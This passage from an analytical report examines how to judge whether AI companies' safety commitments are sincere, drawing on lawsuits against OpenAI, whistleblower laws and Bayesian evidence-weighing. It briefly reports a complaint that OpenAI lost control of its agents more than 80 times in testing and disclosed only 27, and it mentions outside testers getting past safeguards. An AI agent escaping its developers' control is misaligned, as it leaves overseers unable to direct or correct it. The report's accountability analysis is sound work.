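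OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The objection to being singled out may be fair, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were accurate.

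The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The gap is damaging if OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, and less so if it described them as examples or found the others later. If the case reaches discovery, the state could obtain the test records and messages that outside assessors have been unable to see.

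Other plaintiffs have cited insiders' doubts to argue that OpenAI knew its products were dangerous. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026), in a suit about harm to a ChatGPT user, quotes Jan Leike's criticism of the company's safety culture. It describes Sam Altman's reply, that OpenAI had more to do and was committed to doing it, as "hollow assurances". Under the reasoning in Singh, that reply alone is probably too vague to sue over. The allegation that Altman overruled his safety team to release GPT-4o sooner would matter much more, if the lawyers can prove it.

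Florida sued OpenAI in June. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* (2026) lists ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation. The counts concern harm to ChatGPT users, so even if Florida wins, the case would settle little about whether OpenAI follows its framework on catastrophic risk.

### Protection for employees who report

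An employee who suspects that a safety commitment is insincere often can't tell whether the company has broken a law. Four sets of rules could protect her. All of them cover a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong, but they differ in who qualifies and what she may report.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Does it cover a report that a promise is hollow if the company has broken no law? |
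|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Only if she reasonably believes the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | In force for reports about the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Possibly, if the company's conduct defeats the purpose of the Act |
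| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | A bill in Congress | Employees and contractors | Only if the company is failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | In force, and applicable to Anthropic since it went public | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Only if she reasonably believes the company is defrauding its shareholders |

Under SB 53, a company may not punish a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have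 dismissed her anyway.

Journalists and outside evaluators are not on that list of recipients. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR. Even if he is right, it isn't clear that SB 53 would have protected those conversations.

SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee is another weakness. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments limited who qualifies. "Illusion" seems too strong, because an older California law still protects employees generally when they report a suspected violation of law to the authorities or their managers. An engineer on a product team could therefore report a false statement about the framework with protection, but she would have much less protection if she reported a danger without suspecting a violation.

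European law comes closest to covering hollow commitments directly. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the relevant EU rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could argue that a company which runs every test and ignores all the results is defeating the Act's purpose. This argument is plausible, but the protection for AI Act reports is only months old. The directive also works through EU countries' national laws, so an engineer in San Francisco would have trouble relying on it.

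Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report violations of federal law, security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology, or failures to respond to serious dangers. Employees could not sign these rights away, which would weaken exit agreements like the one OpenAI used until 2024. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

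Some hollow promises would still fall outside all of these laws. In 2024, an employee who reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team was getting far less computing power than promised could not have accused the company of breaking its framework, because the pledge was in a separate announcement. If the company repeated the pledge now, she could argue under SB 53 that it was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If the promise concerned a smaller danger and investors had no reason to care about it, she would have to rely on her employer's own policy.

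### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

Companies can reduce their legal risk by promising less. JinkoSolar had to face a lawsuit after describing its equipment, while a court dismissed the case against Cigna, which had made only general statements. The law firm Dorsey (2019) observed that the court had in effect given companies guidance on how to describe their compliance policies, and that Cigna's statements suggested caution because they acknowledged how complex the rules were. A lawyer who applied this advice to a safety framework would replace "two weeks" with "appropriate testing", removing a detail that an assessor could check.

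A mandatory framework limits this because a company can't avoid the subject by publishing nothing. SB 53 requires it to describe its thresholds and safeguards, and to give a public reason if it later weakens them materially. The good-faith exception also helps, since a company isn't penalized for saying it met its two-week rule if it honestly and reasonably believed it had. But the exception covers only statements, so the company could still be penalized for breaking the rule.

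But SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed a framework must be. An earlier draft required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", while the final law requires them to describe how they "approach" each subject. California still has to decide how much detail to demand, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. Its decision could matter elsewhere, because New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

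Companies can also put their legal duties and voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a similar pair. A company could make modest promises in the document it must legally follow and keep the demanding ones in the voluntary document. It would still be liable for materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either, but breaking a voluntary promise would not in itself violate the duty to comply. An assessor should check which document contains each promise and, if the stricter version is only in the voluntary one, ask why.

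Nobody has yet shown how much liability leads AI companies to make vaguer promises. A researcher could count the sentences in each framework that name an action, a trigger and a deadline, and compare versions from before and after January 2026. Developers too small for SB 53's main duties could serve as a comparison group, although they differ from the large ones in many other ways. If only the large companies' promises became vaguer, liability would be a likely cause, but if small developers' promises did too, competition would be a better explanation.

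## Combining the evidence and ruling out other explanations

By this stage an assessor may have found that the company loosened a threshold just before a model would have crossed it, gave a safety team far less money than promised, lost a researcher who resigned in protest, and held back a release at real cost. Critics will cite the resignation and the company will cite the delayed release, but the assessor has to weigh all four findings by asking how likely each would be if the commitment were hollow, and how likely under another explanation.

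### Five explanations for the same signs

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, taught intelligence analysts to compare explanations using a table. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he tells them to list the possible explanations with colleagues who see things differently, because people are poor at thinking of every possibility. They then compare each explanation with the evidence and look for "diagnosticity", meaning how well an item of evidence separates one explanation from another. An item that fits all the explanations equally well doesn't help analysts choose between them, however dramatic it is.

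| Explanation | Wording | Costly decisions | Testimony | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing pretence: managers affirm a promise they don't mean to keep | Loosened just before a trigger, for reasons that don't cover every change | Only those that also bring publicity or fix the product | People from launch meetings say the date was never in question | Staff who see launches approved have the most doubts |
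| Gradual drift: exceptions have become normal and nobody has noticed | Unchanged for years | Fewer with each launch | Current staff sincerely say they keep the rule, but people who left long ago are shocked | High confidence at every rank |
| Good-faith revision: the company changed its mind, then its promise | Some rules looser, others stricter, every change explained | Continue under the new rules | Critics object to the change itself | Staff know what changed and why |
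| Staff disagreement: employees differ about how great the danger is | Stable | Continue | Critics argue about the science | Divided on the danger, but agreed that the company would postpone a launch |
| Unworkable policy: staff follow it, but it can't do what it promises | Detailed on procedure, thin on results | Continue, and may be expensive | Specialists say the safeguards would fail | Specialists trust the company to keep the promise and expect little good from it |

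Somebody criticises the company in every row, so a resignation alone does little to distinguish them. Decisions that involve a sacrifice distinguish them better. Gradual drift is the easiest to miss, because a healthy commitment would also have stable wording and confident staff.

Vague wording in a safety framework is weak evidence that a company is insincere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54 percent, three times the current median. Since nearly every company's framework is vague, a company that means well is almost as likely to have a vague one as a company that doesn't.

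For each explanation, the assessor should look for the observation that would best separate it from its nearest rival.

| Explanation | Nearest rival | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing pretence | Gradual drift | Messages showing that managers knew the rule required a delay and concealed that they were ignoring it |
| Gradual drift | Good-faith revision | No record that anyone ever decided to change the rule |
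| Good-faith revision | Knowing pretence | Drafts of the change from before any model came near the old threshold |
| Staff disagreement | Knowing pretence | The harshest critics, asked privately, still expect the company to postpone a launch that fails its tests |
| Unworkable policy | Staff disagreement | A realistic exercise in which staff follow the policy fully and it fails |

A company may fit more than one row, and climate pledges are a good example. In a sample of 1,972 large companies, the number with long-term net zero targets rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) point out in *Corporate net zero targets* that a company might do little at first because its target is only for show, or because it is sensibly waiting for cheaper technology and clearer government policy. But a difficult goal might instead focus people's efforts and bring early change.

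Dietz and Hastreiter compared companies before and after they adopted a target with similar companies that had none. They found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions, although most estimates suggested a slight decrease. Some of the more demanding management practices did improve, often starting shortly before the company announced its target. They concluded that the targets were "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". Emissions data alone could not have distinguished companies that were pretending from those that were still waiting to cut emissions.

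### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how to combine evidence that points in different directions. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if hollow ÷ chance of the evidence if live).

If an assessor expects a certain kind of loosening at 60 of 100 companies with hollow commitments and at 20 of 100 with live ones, finding it at a company multiplies the odds that its commitments are hollow by 60/20, or 3.

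The company is invented and the numbers in this table are illustrative. The assessor starts by assuming a 30 percent chance that the company's commitment is hollow, or odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43.

| Evidence | Multiplier | Odds afterwards | Chance that the commitment is hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.43 | 30% |
| A threshold loosened just before a model would have crossed it | 3 | 1.3 | 56% |
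| Funding far below the pledge | 5 | 6.4 | 87% |
| A critical resignation | 1.5 | 9.6 | 91% |
| A release held back at real cost | 1/4 | 2.4 | 71% |

The resignation has a small multiplier because people also resign in protest from companies that keep their promises. The release has a large effect because it passes the costly-decision test. Someone who didn't know about the release would have stopped at 91 percent.

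The starting figure of 30 percent is a guess, but data on emissions targets offer a rough check. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, studied 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. They found that 88 had missed their targets, and could find no outcome for another 320. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, the researchers examined 117 of those 320 and found that 63 percent would have missed. If 63 percent of all 320 missed, about 28 percent of the 1,041 companies fell short. A company can miss a target it took seriously, so this shows only that 30 percent is a reasonable place to start.

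The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Odds | Chance that the commitment is hollow |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 10 percent | 0.63 | 38% |
| Start at 50 percent | 5.6 | 85% |
| The loosening counts for nothing (multiplier of 1) | 0.80 | 45% |
| The funding counts for less (2) | 0.96 | 49% |
| The resignation counts for nothing (1) | 1.6 | 62% |
| The held-back release counts for nothing (1) | 9.6 | 91% |

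The assessor would learn more by finding out why the company held back the release, or how it calculated the funding, than by interviewing another critic.

Two people can also agree on which way every item points and still reach opposite conclusions. A defender of the company might choose multipliers of 1.5, 2, 1.1 and 1/10 and arrive at 12 percent, while a critic might choose 5, 8, 2 and 1/2 and arrive at 94 percent.

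Political scientists who use this method have the same problem. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, describe a hypothetical researcher with twelve observations about the collapse of a democracy, nine for her theory and three against. The evidence multiplies the odds in favour of her theory by 156,250 with her weights, but only by about 15 with a sceptical colleague's. López and colleagues suggest ignoring the strength of each observation and counting only how many fall on each side. The nine-to-three count then multiplies the odds by about 21 or about 2.7, depending on how generously one treats the rival theory.

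Counting items would work poorly for our assessor, because she has only four and they differ greatly in strength. But she can publish her multipliers and let readers substitute their own. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, concede that such numbers are partly arbitrary and say they are mainly useful for showing exactly where people disagree. They also suggest treating evidence as decisive when it multiplies the odds by about 1,000, whereas the four items in the example together multiply them by less than six.

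Fairfield and Charman also warn against testing a theory only against its negation, since a theory can be false in countless ways. A suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against him if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. Likewise, the multiplier for the loosened threshold may be 3 if the main rival explanation is staff disagreement, which gives managers no reason to change the rule at that moment. It should be closer to 1 if the main rival is good-faith revision, because companies often discover what is wrong with a rule just before they have to follow it.

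A company's explanations need the same care. Fairfield and Charman argue that when someone tells a researcher something, the evidence is that the person said it, which leaves open whether it is true. A spokesperson who says that the company delayed a model for safety would probably say so whether the commitment was hollow or genuine, so the statement has a multiplier near 1. Only the delay itself can be stronger evidence.

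### Ten reports of one dispute

Multiplying works only if each item adds new information. Suppose ten news reports describe a dispute in which managers overruled a safety team, and the assessor counts each report as doubling the odds. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the chance of a hollow commitment from 30 percent to 99.8 percent. If all ten reporters relied on the same two people, the reports may be worth little more than one report. A combined multiplier of 2.5 would raise the chance to only 52 percent.

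Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses his example to explain the error of double-counting evidence. It adds that two newspapers relying on one wire service report would be better than two copies, but not as good as two separate investigations. In experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, 2019), many people failed to correct for double-counting, so their beliefs swung too far when they heard the same story again.

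Trained analysts make this mistake too. Before the Iraq war, US intelligence agencies relied heavily on an informant known as Curveball, who lied about biological weapons. The commission that reviewed the failure called this reliance the "primary reason" the agencies misjudged Iraq's biological weapons program, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. His story even influenced their assessments of matters he didn't claim to have inside knowledge about.

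Even weak correlations between observations matter. In López and colleagues' example with twelve observations, the multiplier fell from about 21 to about 14 when they allowed for a correlation of only 0.02, and to about 2 with a correlation of 0.30.

An assessor should therefore trace each report to the event behind it and give each event one multiplier. For connected events, Fairfield and Charman's rule is to ask how surprising the new event is given the earlier ones. Suppose the researcher in the worked example resigned because her team was short of money. The assessor has already counted the shortage, and a researcher without resources might leave whether the commitment was hollow or live. The resignation therefore adds almost no evidence, and the chance that the commitment is hollow falls from 71 to 62 percent. The same rule applies to the company's side, so five executives repeating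 one prepared statement count as one source.

### Reading backwards from a disaster

After an accident, the warnings look obvious. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people who knew the outcome judged it 61 percent likely when told to use hindsight, and 50 percent likely when told to judge as if in advance. Some had given the hindsight judgement first and still lowered their estimates, so asking people to set the outcome aside seems to help.

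An assessor can also test whether knowing the outcome influences her reviewers' judgement. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors the same psychiatric case with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident. She could give three groups of reviewers the same launch file and tell only one group that criminals later misused the model. If that group finds far more fault with the testing, knowing about the misuse has influenced its judgement.

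Choosing cases because they ended badly causes a different error, which setting the outcome aside won't correct. Investigators examined NASA, BP and Boeing in detail because people had died. Companies where the same complaints and waivers led to nothing rarely get that scrutiny. Suppose investigators find repeated waivers at nine out of ten organizations that had a disaster. If they would also find them at six out of ten that didn't, the multiplier is only 1.5.

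*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) found that many people fail to allow for information they don't see. Quiet failures go unseen, as do quiet successes. Lu and her co-authors found that 88 companies had missed their emissions targets. Only three of them received any media coverage for it, although new targets attract plenty.

An unbalanced search, such as one that relies on volunteers, has a similar effect. In the example from López and colleagues, one of the nine supporting observations was a secret memo. Counting it as ten ordinary observations raised the multiplier from about 21 to more than 2,300. The multiplier would have fallen back to 20 if the researcher had been 2.33 times as likely to find an observation supporting her theory as one opposing it.

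### Treating every revision as betrayal

All twelve companies METR compared say how they will update their frameworks, so a revision alone is almost no evidence of bad faith. An assessor should give weight to when the revision was made, whether it weakens or strengthens the commitments, and whether the stated reasons explain it.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is a hard case. Williams and Freund thought dropping the commitment was better than keeping it and relying on its exceptions later, and their view of the new policy improved as they studied it. But they also understood why people who had thought the commitment was binding trusted the company less.

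Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version, and thezvi points out that he was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. His reasons may be entirely sincere, but they can't show whether the people who made the promise in 2023 meant to keep it. An assessor should treat the sincerity of the revision and the sincerity of the original promise as separate questions, and seek testimony from different people on each.

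Critics who call every revision a betrayal also encourage hollow commitments, because a company that discovers a fault in one of its rules can then best protect its reputation by keeping the rule on paper but not following it.

### A theory that nothing could refute

Some critics believe that a company is secretly only pretending to honour its safety commitment, and they interpret any evidence to fit that belief. If the company launches on schedule, they conclude that it ignored its testers, and if it delays, they conclude that it wanted the publicity. They also assume that staff who praise the commitment are afraid and that staff who criticise it are telling the truth.

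An assessor who counts a launch on schedule after failed tests as evidence that a company's commitment is hollow must also count a delay as evidence that it isn't. Suppose that when a model fails its tests, companies with hollow commitments delay the launch 20 percent of the time and companies with real ones 80 percent. If the assessor starts with a 30 percent chance that the commitment is hollow, a delay lowers that chance to 10 percent and a launch on schedule raises it to 63 percent. The assessor should expect a delay 62 percent of the time, and the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, equals the original 30 percent. A critic who thinks hollow companies delay just as often as others, for the publicity, has to accept that a launch on schedule is no evidence either.

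A company's defenders, like its critics, can build a theory that no evidence could refute, in which every loosened rule reflects experience and every critic has a grudge. The assessor can ask both sides what they would expect to find in the records if they were wrong. People do sometimes conceal pretence successfully, but the assessor can't test a critic's claim if the critic can't name any record that would change his mind.

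### Deciding in advance what would clear the company

The assessor should answer that question herself before she sees the evidence, and give someone else a dated copy. For the company with the pathogen promise, she might write that she will consider the commitment live if she finds all of the following:

- Outside testers got past the safeguards at least once, and the company postponed the launch every time they did.
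- In ten launches chosen at random, managers approved the release only after the test results came in.
- Most of the staff who prepare launches expect the company to postpone one that fails, and too few people skipped the survey to reverse that result.

She can also set numerical limits. For example, she might clear the company if the chance of a hollow commitment is below 10 percent, call the commitment hollow if it is above 90 percent, and otherwise report that she doesn't know. At 71 percent, she would report that she doesn't know about the company in the worked example. If the company held back two more releases at real cost, for unrelated reasons and each with a multiplier of 1/4, the chance would fall to 13 percent. A third would bring it down to 4 percent. A company that behaves well can therefore clear itself, though it may take years.

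Passing these tests would show only that the company's commitment is not hollow. The policy could still be unworkable, so the assessor also has to find out whether the safeguards would stop an attacker.

### A checklist, cheapest steps first

An assessor can do the first five steps from her desk. She should update the odds after each later step, and stop when no further evidence she could realistically get would change her conclusion.

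1. Write down the promise, the rival explanations and what would clear the company.
2. Read the current text and compare it with earlier versions.
3. List every known occasion when keeping the promise would have been costly, what the company did, and what else could explain it.
4. Trace published testimony back to the events behind it, and count each event once.
5. Calculate the odds, then change each number to see which matters most.
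6. Ask the company for the record that would settle that number.
7. Interview former staff, including some who left without complaint, about the same decisions.
8. Survey current staff, through an outside organization if possible.
9. Send in a reviewer who can choose her own records and publish what she finds.
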